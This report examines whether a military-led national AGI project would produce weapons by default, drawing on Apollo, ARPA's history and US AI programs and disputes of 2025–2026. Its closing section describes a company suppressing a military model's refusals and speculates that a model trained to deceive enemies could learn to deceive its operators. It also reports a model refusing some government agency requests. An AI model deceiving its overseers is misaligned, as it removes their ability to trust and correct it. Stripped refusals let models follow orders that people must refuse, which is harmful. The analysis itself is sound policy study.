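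The Saturn V moon rocket would have made a poor weapon because it was enormous, took a long time to prepare and burned liquid hydrogen in its upper stages, while a missile has to be ready to launch at short notice. Some of the technology was useful to the armed forces, but NASA couldn't have turned its main product into a weapon by giving it to a different user.

An AGI model that can design drugs and write software might also be immediately useful to an intelligence agency. Congress could copy NASA's charter, with a civilian agency and a public goal such as curing a disease, but the Department of Defense would still want the model. If it had to build its own, the two agencies would compete for the same chips and researchers. *Clarity or collaboration (2017)*, which uses a formal model of government agencies, found that keeping competing missions in one organization can be better than separating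 them when the underlying work needs coordination, a condition that fits an AGI project better than it fits Apollo.

Apollo also supports the idea that a program's founding purpose determines what it makes. At the November 1962 meeting, Webb wanted to protect the wider space program, including Centaur, a rocket for launching probes to the moon and planets. Kennedy replied that everything they did should be tied to reaching the moon before the Russians, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *JFK White House recordings*. Webb could defend Centaur only by explaining how it would help with the landing. Centaur did help, because engineers used what they learned from its liquid hydrogen engines to build the Saturn V. In a project founded on military superiority, people working on drug discovery would similarly have to justify their work by explaining its military use.

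A secret AGI project seems likely to produce weapons and intelligence tools by default if the Department of Defense pays for it and the project's leaders expect it to settle a short race. A public project with a civilian charter and decades to work in seems much less likely to do so, but people who want a project for military superiority have little reason to choose such a charter. Two days after telling Webb that Apollo needed a military use, Kennedy offered the Soviet Union a joint trip to the moon in a speech at the United Nations. He could make that offer because the prestige of a landing could be shared, whereas a country can't share a military lead with its rival without giving up that lead.

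## What did ARPA, founded after Sputnik, produce for soldiers and for civilians?

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Department of Defense renamed DARPA in 1972, has always been a military agency, but it is best known for funding the network that grew into the internet. People who expect civilians to gain from a military AGI project can cite that history. The agency's other programs produced weapons, intelligence tools and a few more civilian successes, and some failed.

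### An agency without a fixed mission

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. It had already tested an intercontinental missile, and it launched a second satellite in November. President Eisenhower and his advisers concluded that the armed services, which each had their own space plans, were managing advanced research badly. Neil McElroy, who became secretary of defense five days after the Sputnik launch, wanted a separate agency that answered to him. The Air Force objected that the agency would duplicate existing work, and the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee questioned whether McElroy could create it without a new law. McElroy signed the directive founding ARPA on February 7, 1958, according to DARPA's *ARPA is born*.

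The directive that established ARPA made it responsible for whatever advanced projects the secretary of defense assigned to it. The directive doesn't mention weapons or technological surprise, although a popular account, repeated by Defense Media Network, holds that the agency's charter was to prevent such surprise. A law enacted five days after the directive was narrower, authorizing research that would "pertain to weapons systems and military requirements". It also let the Defense Department run any space projects the president chose, but only for a year.

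Space dominated ARPA's first full budget of about half a billion dollars. But Eisenhower wanted a civilian agency to lead in space, and NASA took over ARPA's civilian projects when it opened on October 1, 1958. One was TIROS, a weather satellite that became the prototype for those in use today, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*. The armed services later took back most of the military space work, and by fiscal 1961 ARPA's budget had fallen to just over $200 million. Herbert York, ARPA's first chief scientist, thought the loss was lucky. Van Atta reports in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* that York said an agency occupied with space would never have done many of the things that made ARPA famous, including the internet.

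### Vela and Agile

In 1959, ARPA began working on ways to detect nuclear tests. The United States was negotiating a test ban with the Soviet Union and needed to know whether it could catch a violation. The program, called Vela, cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Its first satellites went up in October 1963, a week after a treaty took effect that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. To detect underground tests, Vela paid for about 120 standardized earthquake-monitoring stations in some 60 countries.

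Vela was built for intelligence analysts and arms control negotiators, but scientists also gained a lot from it. Seismologists used the stations' records to map earthquakes along the edges of the Earth's moving plates, which helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. In 1967 the satellites detected flashes of gamma rays that turned out to come from deep space, and astronomers have studied these bursts ever since. The intelligence tool came first, which is consistent with the prediction about default deliverables, but the same instruments served civilian science with little extra work.

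ARPA's Project Agile began in 1961 to find equipment and tactics for South Vietnamese and other allied forces fighting guerrillas. At its height, it cost tens of millions of dollars a year. ARPA sent 1,000 AR-15 rifles to Vietnam for trials, and the favorable results helped persuade the US military to adopt the rifle as the M16. Van Atta credits Agile with radar that could detect intruders through foliage, a quiet surveillance aircraft and early work on night vision. Other projects, including a mechanical horse, failed.

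Agile's effect on civilians was mostly harmful. In 1961 the project tested chemical defoliants, and over the next decade the US military sprayed roughly 20 million gallons of herbicides, including Agent Orange, exposing millions of Vietnamese as well as American soldiers. The journalist Sharon Weinberger treats this counterinsurgency work as central to the agency's history in *The Imagineers of War* (2017). By the mid-1970s, the agency had dropped Agile and handed missile defense to the Army, according to *DARPA*, a volume published for the agency's 60th anniversary.

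The war also affected the rest of the agency. John Foster, the Department of Defense's research director, cut materials science to help pay for work on Southeast Asia. When he defended ARPA's budget to Congress, he mentioned that its computing office had helped General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, with data processing. Foster was also trying to save the agency, which senior officials had considered abolishing in 1966, and the easiest way to do so was to show that it was useful in Vietnam.

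### Licklider's computing office

ARPA hired J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist, in October 1962 to run its research on command and control, the systems commanders use to receive information and give orders. Licklider's broader goal was for people to work with computers interactively, at a time when most users handed in a stack of punched cards and waited for the results.

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, reports that ARPA's director was busy with missile defense and mostly left Licklider alone. Licklider's largest early project was Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to share one computer. ARPA justified it to the military as command-and-control research, and it received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. About a third of the project's annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives.

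The office's budget was only $9 million in 1962 and $15 million in 1965. But computer science was such a small field that within two years of opening, the office was giving it more money than all other federal agencies combined, according to the National Research Council.

Robert Taylor, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1966, started the ARPANET so that researchers could use one another's computers remotely. Contrary to a common myth, ARPA did not build it to survive a nuclear war, although Paul Baran, a RAND engineer, had separately designed a network for that purpose. The ARPANET had four sites in 1970 and 23 a year later. Robert Kahn of ARPA and Vinton Cerf, then a university researcher, later developed the rules the internet still uses to exchange data between separate networks.

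The network's first users were mostly computer scientists working for ARPA. The Department of Defense split off a network for its own use in 1983. Most civilians went online only in the 1990s, about 30 years after Licklider started work. By then the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, had taken over much of the job and built a larger academic network on the same rules.

### The Mansfield Amendment

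In November 1969, the U.S. Congress tried to get the military out of research that civilian agencies could fund. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the Department of Defense from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". People call the section the Mansfield Amendment after Senator Mike Mansfield, its most vocal defender, although Senator William Fulbright introduced it.

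Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), checked how the department had applied the rule and reported in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* that the armed services had reviewed about 6,600 projects and disqualified 434. Only 220 of these involved money from fiscal 1970, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2% of that year's research funds. The department had given no detailed criteria, so the results were inconsistent. The Navy, for instance, at first disqualified five of its 200 general physics projects, then raised the number to 47. It also dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay because most sailors don't serve long enough to benefit.

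ARPA disqualified none of its own projects. It read the law more broadly than the military services did and put its projects through fewer reviews. GAO thought some of them were questionable, including a $9.6 million effort to develop computer tools for behavioral science, which seemed better suited to the NSF.

Congress softened the law's wording to a "potential relationship" for fiscal 1971 and dropped it a year later. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* reported that the department was applying the test even to money left over from earlier years, which the law didn't cover. Eberhardt Rechtin, ARPA's director at the time, later argued that the damage was permanent because officials became afraid to fund anything without an obvious military use. Physics Today also described physicists who worried that if they called their work militarily relevant to keep their funding, they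 would have to defend it to militant students.

ARPA's funding for its three main AI centers, at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, did not fall much, according to the National Research Council, but researchers lost some freedom as the agency demanded more interim reports and tangible results. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the amendment, because the new head of ARPA's computing office, appointed in 1969, set up a formal AI program with its own budget line, which would have invited more scrutiny anyway. In 1973 a British report by the mathematician James Lighthill cast doubt on the whole field and singled out robotics. An American panel then raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money away from robotics.

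The amendment's supporters wanted civilian agencies to pay for civilian science, and they partly succeeded. The NSF's computing office increased its spending on basic research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973. But the amendment also gave Defense Department managers a reason to make the research they kept more military. A similar rule for an AGI project could keep it from taking over civilian research, but could also make weapons a more dominant part of its work.

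### Selling AI through military demonstrations

By the early 1980s, Kahn was running the computing office and wanted much more money for research. Roland and Shiman (2002) write in *Strategic Computing* that he conceived a new program as "a source of patronage for his professional family" of computer researchers. Japan had just announced an ambitious computer project, and Kahn and DARPA's leaders argued that national security depended on a strong American computer industry. In securitization theory, this was a successful move because Congress provided the money.

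This was Strategic Computing, the early attempt at AGI that Levin and Maas described. In 1983, DARPA promised each service a demonstration:

- The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" that responded to a fighter pilot's spoken commands.
- The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself across hostile terrain.
- The Navy would get software to help commanders manage a battle.

*Computer technology*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* review of Roland and Shiman's book, notes that DARPA chose these systems to appeal to the armed services. About 60% of the program's money went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main software and AI contractors were established defense companies.

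The National Research Council reprinted figures that show how the balance of federal AI research changed:

| Federal spending on AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44 million | $86 million |
| Applied research | $62 million | $188 million |
| Applied share of total | 58% | 69% |
| Department of Defense's share of applied research | 92% | 95% |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled, so the military demonstrations didn't deprive it of money. But funding for applied research tripled, and almost all of it came from the Department of Defense. The distinction between the two is somewhat arbitrary, since the government counted Strategic Computing as applied research even though its goals required fundamental advances.

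The program never achieved machine intelligence, though Roland and Shiman credit it with significant technical successes. Contractors struggled to meet the demonstration milestones, and a small industry that made specialized AI computers collapsed. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the book, suggests that many of the goals were ahead of their time. Speech recognition did better. Two researchers from a 1970s DARPA speech program founded Dragon Systems, which won a contract from the agency in 1986 and released a dictation program that ordinary people could use in 1997.

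The military got its best return from software that planned the movement of troops and supplies during the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991. A former ARPA director reportedly thought this system had justified everything the agency ever spent on AI. Robot vehicles, a very different use of AI, had helped persuade the armed services to support the technology.

### Stealth aircraft and vaccines

In the 1970s, DARPA's studies of how technology could offset the larger forces of the Soviet Union and its allies in Europe led to research on stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect. Lockheed flew a test aircraft called Have Blue in December 1977. The Air Force put a stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, into service in 1983 and hid its existence from the public until 1988. Civilians got almost nothing from stealth technology, probably less because of secrecy than because airlines need air traffic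 controllers to be able to see their planes.

Soldiers and civilians shared a need for vaccines. In 2013, DARPA awarded the biotechnology company Moderna up to $25 million to develop treatments from messenger RNA, which carries the instructions cells use to make proteins. The agency wanted a fast way to protect troops from a new disease or a biological weapon. Moderna's Covid vaccine reached the public in December 2020. DARPA had backed the idea early but was one of several supporters. University scientists had worked on messenger RNA for decades, largely with civilian health funding, and in 2020 Moderna received far more from federal health agencies than DARPA had ever given it.

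### Why civilians benefited

Open publication was one of the main reasons. Around 1980, the Department of Defense ran two programs to improve computer chips. DARPA's program, VLSI, published its results, classified nothing and paid for research with only indirect military uses. The other program, VHSIC, restricted publication and required direct relevance to defense.

VLSI's budget rose from less than $15 million in 1979 to more than $93 million in 1982. Its research helped launch Sun Microsystems and Silicon Graphics, two of the most successful computer companies of the period, and produced chip designs that both companies used. VHSIC spent more than $900 million during the 1980s, but according to the National Research Council, few of its chips reached even the weapons they were meant for. Besides being less open than VLSI, VHSIC aimed for smaller improvements and was slowed by military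 electronics purchasing. Still, the restricted program doesn't seem to have served soldiers any better than the open one.

University contractors helped spread the results of ARPA's research. ARPA concentrated its money in a few places, such as MIT and Stanford, which used it to train far more students than they could employ. Graduates who left took the agency's tools and ideas to companies and other universities. The agency also gave universities money to buy workstations, and these purchases made up 80% of Sun Microsystems' sales in its first year.

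Much of this took a long time. DARPA's early speech program began 26 years before Dragon's dictation software went on sale. ARPA's contracts ran for several years, so graduate students could count on funding to finish their degrees. Licklider and those who followed him also chose successors who shared his vision. The agency as a whole was less patient, as Foster's changes during the Vietnam War show.

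Managers could also act on their own judgment. In the computing office, a program manager with an idea needed approval from only two people, the office's director and the head of ARPA. According to the Good Science Project, managers talked to researchers informally, so the agency had often more or less agreed to a proposal by the time it arrived. A later law requiring more competition for contracts made this harder. The informal system was fast, but it favored researchers the managers already knew.

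A secret AGI project would give up open publication almost by definition. It could hire professors, but their students couldn't publish the work or take it to a startup. It would probably also lack patience, because its leaders would expect the race to end within a few years. The only condition it could easily keep is managerial discretion, which would mostly help it build weapons faster without the others.

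Licklider could pursue a civilian vision inside a military agency partly because nobody expected his computers to decide the Cold War. His office accounted for only about a twentieth of ARPA's budget in 1965, and the agency's director was focused on missiles. A national AGI project couldn't reproduce this advantage either, because AI would be its whole purpose and senior officials would want a say in what it did.

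An AGI could still help civilians in a way the ARPANET couldn't. A general model might design drugs as soon as doctors had access to it, without decades of published research first. But someone in charge would have to decide to give them access, whereas ARPA's civilian benefits usually spread without such a decision.

### Would a civilian agency have done better?

People remember DARPA's successes much better than its failures. A commentary in Fortune (2025) traces technologies essential to Nvidia and Google Cloud to DARPA's investments in the 1980s. The claim has some merit, but few commentaries cover failures such as the mechanical horse. A fair test would list everything the agency paid for and count how much of it reached civilians. Famous examples can't provide that figure, because people chose them for having succeeded. Missile defense, the agency's largest program for most of the 1960s,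 has no civilian legacy to match the internet.

Civilian and private money also paid for some of the work that people credit to ARPA. The National Research Council's history gives several examples. The private Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. An NSF grant supported the shared computer system that Project MAC started with, and NASA helped fund an early AI program that worked out the structure of chemicals. None of this funding was on ARPA's scale, but it suggests that computing would have advanced without the military, perhaps more slowly.

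In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, another review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen points out that while Strategic Computing spent huge sums on AI, Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web with almost no financial support. Bowen wonders what would have happened if the program had backed networking instead. Berners-Lee worked at CERN, a European physics laboratory that does no military research, so the web is evidence that civilian institutions can produce inventions this important. But the web ran on a network that DARPA had spent years developing.

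The NSF was the obvious civilian alternative to ARPA, and in the 1960s it would probably have done the job worse. It relied on panels of outside scientists, who tended to favor individual projects over large teams, and it had to spread its money around the country. Presidential administrations could also overrule it, as Nixon's did in curtailing the NSF's work on computer networks, which the administration considered a matter for private business. Congress could have chosen to run a civilian agency differently. It has since copied DARPA's model for energy, with ARPA-E, which began awarding money in 2009, and for health, with ARPA-H in 2022. Both are much younger than DARPA, so it will be years before anyone can fairly compare their records with DARPA's.

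## What have US government AI programs asked for since 2025?

The AI programs the US government has started since 2025 are the closest evidence of what an AGI project founded on military superiority would be asked to produce, although none of them is an AGI project. This is because officials have given them money, deadlines and lists of things to make. The Department of Defense and the Department of Energy both describe AI as a race but have asked for quite different products.

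### The January 2026 memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. (The administration has used that name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) He ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to users within six months.

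| Project | Category | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Find new ways to fight with and against AI, by pairing elite units with technology companies |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Build AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up simulations, to stay ahead of enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
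| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give leading AI models to the department's three million personnel |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Work out how to build agents for office work |

Three projects are for warfighting, two for intelligence and two for administration, which Hegseth called "enterprise". Open Arsenal could equally count as warfighting, since it produces weapons.

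The count is weak evidence about an AGI project, because armed forces would order military products whatever they thought about a race. It also doesn't show how spending is divided, because Hegseth gave no budget for any of the seven projects and put other initiatives in a classified annex.

Hegseth wanted the department to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also planned to benefit from the hundreds of billions of dollars companies were investing. The memo doesn't mention AGI. Under its plan, the government is a demanding customer, much as Alexandr Wang recommended, rather than the owner of a project like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted.

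The contract language in Hegseth's memo removes the supplier's say over how the military uses a model. AI companies usually have a usage policy that lists what customers agree not to do. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave the department's head of purchasing 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Under that wording, an officer who wants to use a model for targeting doesn't need the company's permission or a new contract.

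The law then becomes the main limit, and it leaves many decisions to the department. NSCAI's members trusted the department's procedures to keep autonomous weapons under human authority, but those procedures are largely department policy, which a secretary can change. Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He didn't define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean making a model do what its makers intend, but which officials also use to mean agreement between offices. He asked for monthly figures on how fast the projects deployed AI, and for other figures on how much people used it and how much it helped. He did not ask for a measure of how often the systems failed or caused harm. Managers who have to report speed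 but not failures or harm will probably pay more attention to speed.

### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy's program began with similar language. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the November 24 executive order that created it, President Trump wrote that America was in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order's aims include faster scientific discovery, stronger national security, "energy dominance" and more productive workers.

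Trump gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the mission to work on. The list had to cover six fields, none of them weapons: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and computer chips.

The order asks for a shared research platform rather than an AGI. The platform is meant to connect federal supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories so that AI agents can test hypotheses and run experiments. Users can also access leading commercial models through it, according to CDO Magazine. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* reports that the first funding round opened the mission's cloud service to 342 organizations, including universities and private companies. The mission is much more open than the secret project that most advocates of a race have in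 mind.

In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges. *Nuclear News' DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security (2026)* describes one that aims to build nuclear plants at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. NEI Magazine counted seven challenges on civil nuclear work and three on nuclear weapons and deterrence. More than 15 agencies then developed the longer list in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, which has 33 challenges:

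| Subject | Challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | Finding cures for childhood cancer |
| Industry | 5 | Securing supplies of critical minerals |
| Infrastructure and energy | 7 | Delivering fusion power sooner |
| Basic science | 8 | Discovering quantum algorithms |
| Security | 9 | Designing weapon components faster |

Three of the nine security challenges are about designing or producing weapons. One would cut the development time for conventional and nuclear weapons from years to months, to "sustain a decisive advantage in the pace of weapons innovation". The other six include detecting biological threats, tracing nuclear material to its source and finding out what unfamiliar software does. The three weapons challenges make up about 9% of all the challenges in the program, which its founder compared to the Manhattan Project.

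The research awards are also mostly civilian. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 projects chosen in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear facilities more cheaply and safely. In October, the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million, for work on subjects including fusion, RNA, geothermal energy, rare-earth metals and particle physics. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reported that the department also announced $96 million for early-career researchers.

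These awards are only a sample of the mission's spending. The 12 October awards equal about 3% of the more than $5 billion that federal agencies had committed by July, and the department would probably not announce classified work in the same way.

The mission's first product came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA used AI, two supercomputers and 3D printing to develop a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide, which its scientists dropped from 32,000 feet over a US Army test site in Utah in May 2026. NNSA (2026) called the vehicle the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform, and said it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. The announcement came four weeks before the department chose its first 278 research projects.

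This fits the prediction that security products would come first, even though Aires Tide is a proof of concept and not a weapon. But the mission's purpose may have had little to do with the order. The weapons laboratories already had supercomputers, factories and a test site, while university teams had to apply for money. Security agencies might get the same head start in a national AGI project, since they already have secure computers and cleared staff.

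The armed forces also expect to benefit from the rest of the platform. In the January memo, Hegseth promised to support it and use it for military AI work. The Genesis Mission shows that a government can talk about a race and still fund a lot of civilian science, at least when it gives the work to a department that already does such science and lets outsiders take part. It doesn't show that the results will stay civilian.

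### The two uses Anthropic refused

The "any lawful use" clause soon led to a dispute with Anthropic. Defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that both sides accept. Anthropic let defense users do more with Claude than ordinary customers could, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The two uses it prohibited were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't directly see what the department did with the model.

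In fall 2025, during talks about using Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept.

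Hegseth said that if Anthropic didn't drop the restrictions on Claude, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government uses to exclude suppliers that might expose it to spying or sabotage. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told defense contractors to stop doing business with the company. Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

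Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans, because AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help it replace Claude if it wanted a different supplier.

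The government mainly argued that no company should have a veto over how the armed forces operate. Elected leaders answer to voters for military decisions, and a commander can't easily plan around a supplier's policies. Officials also said they couldn't trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Their court filings repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

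The veto argument is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, and Anthropic accepted that the department could do so. Google stopped working on an earlier version of the military's Maven program after employees protested in 2018, and the department did not label Google a supply chain risk. The lawsuits were about whether the government could go further than changing suppliers.

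### Conflicting court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. One went to a federal trial court in California and the other to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that reviews designations under a 2018 supply chain law.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

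Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on Anthropic having backdoor access to Claude after delivery, which Anthropic did not have. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

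Lin thought officials hadn't behaved as if they feared sabotage. They had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security, kept negotiating after the designation, and were discussing the use of Anthropic's newer Mythos model in sensitive work. It would be strange for a government to seek more software from a supplier it believed might sabotage it, though a government can want a product and still distrust the company that makes it.

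On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. They held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the 2018 law or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Both courts started from the fact that nobody can fully predict an AI model. Lin reasoned that this is true of every advanced model, so it can't explain why the government singled out Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing in Washington, Katsas and Rao suggested that an unpredictable model from a supplier the government doesn't trust could be reason enough. The two rulings cover different designations, so one doesn't cancel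 the other, but they conflict on whether the government acted constitutionally.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

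Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act may matter more for a national AGI project than the designation does. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested that the same act could bring the leading companies' AGI work under government contract. Hegseth didn't carry out the threat, so no court has ruled on whether the act can force a company to drop limits on how the military uses its model. If it can, companies in a state project could not prohibit any lawful military use of their models. Even if a contract permits a use, the government might still need the company to retrain the model to do it well.

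### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office says the system combines and analyzes sensor data to detect objects in real time.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. At that pace human approval can easily become a formality, although reviewers may have had more than 86 seconds per target because many teams can work at once.

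One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Department of Defense had not released its findings by November 26.

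Claude's role in the strike is even less clear. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, which is plausible because the department had given itself 180 days to remove Claude. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. This is consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic couldn't directly see how the department used its models.

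If the reports about Claude are right, a general model built mainly for commercial customers was part of a targeting system within about two years of the military first using it. For that, the government needed a contract and a contractor to connect the model to military data, but not a national AGI project.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the AGI committee

In October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that coordinates federal work on AI. The choice of an intelligence official rather than a science official is some evidence that the White House sees advanced AI as a security matter. If the force had a budget for building AI or a list of products, that would be a much better guide to what the government wants to make.

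Congress has addressed AGI more directly. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for military program managers, Courtney points out that managers have to follow the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 as well as Hegseth's demand for speed. In that act, Congress told the secretary of defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 to study how AI might develop toward AGI, including in rival countries, and to propose a policy for how the department should evaluate, adopt and control such systems. Congress did not tell the committee to build AGI.

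## Does demand for offensive capability conflict with safety training?

Companies train their models to decline many requests about violence and hacking, so a model may refuse a military use that a contract permits. To develop weapons with such a model, a national AGI project would have to change that training. It is less clear whether the project could do so without making the model less honest or harder to control.

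### What safety training does

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training uses the same methods. If graders reward the model for refusing to help with a burglary, it learns to refuse similar requests. Developers also add safeguards outside the model, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests.

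Safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, stay within its instructions and accept human correction. Military demand for offensive capability directly conflicts only with the refusals. A model that won't help with an attack is useless to someone planning one, but the planner still wants it to hit only the chosen target and to stop when told.

A single set of weights produces all of a model's behavior, so changing one behavior may change others. For example, a model trained to help mislead an enemy might learn to deceive only enemies, or it might learn that deception is a good way to finish a task, in which case it could deceive its operators too.

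### Models for government users

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. The company said the models refused less often when working with classified information and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but it gave no refusal rates.

The most detailed public figures come from EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes models for the armed forces. For FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might consider unsafe. The company put them to 31 general-purpose models and three military ones. These are some of the results:

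| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B after the company suppressed refusals | 69.5% | 29.0% |

The remaining responses were evasive or blank, or showed a lack of knowledge. The veterans chose questions likely to cause refusals, so soldiers would meet far fewer of them in ordinary work.

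Military training alone hardly changed how often EdgeRunner 20B refused requests. Suppressing refusals directly reduced them much more, and the model's scores on other military tasks fell by only 2% on average. This suggests that refusals can be removed with little loss of performance. But the company's other tests covered subjects such as science, math and following simple instructions, like writing a minimum number of words. They didn't measure whether the model would stay within its limits during a long operation.

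FitzGerald and colleagues want military models that never refuse, which is also the kind of product their company sells. American soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, so such a model would follow orders that a soldier is required to refuse.

### Leaving out the skill

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning to attack. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to let anyone download the model. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

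The cuts lowered the share of tasks that the model solved from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Much of a model's hacking ability seems to come from general skill at programming and problem-solving. A civilian AGI would therefore probably be useful for attack even if its developers left out the most dangerous material.

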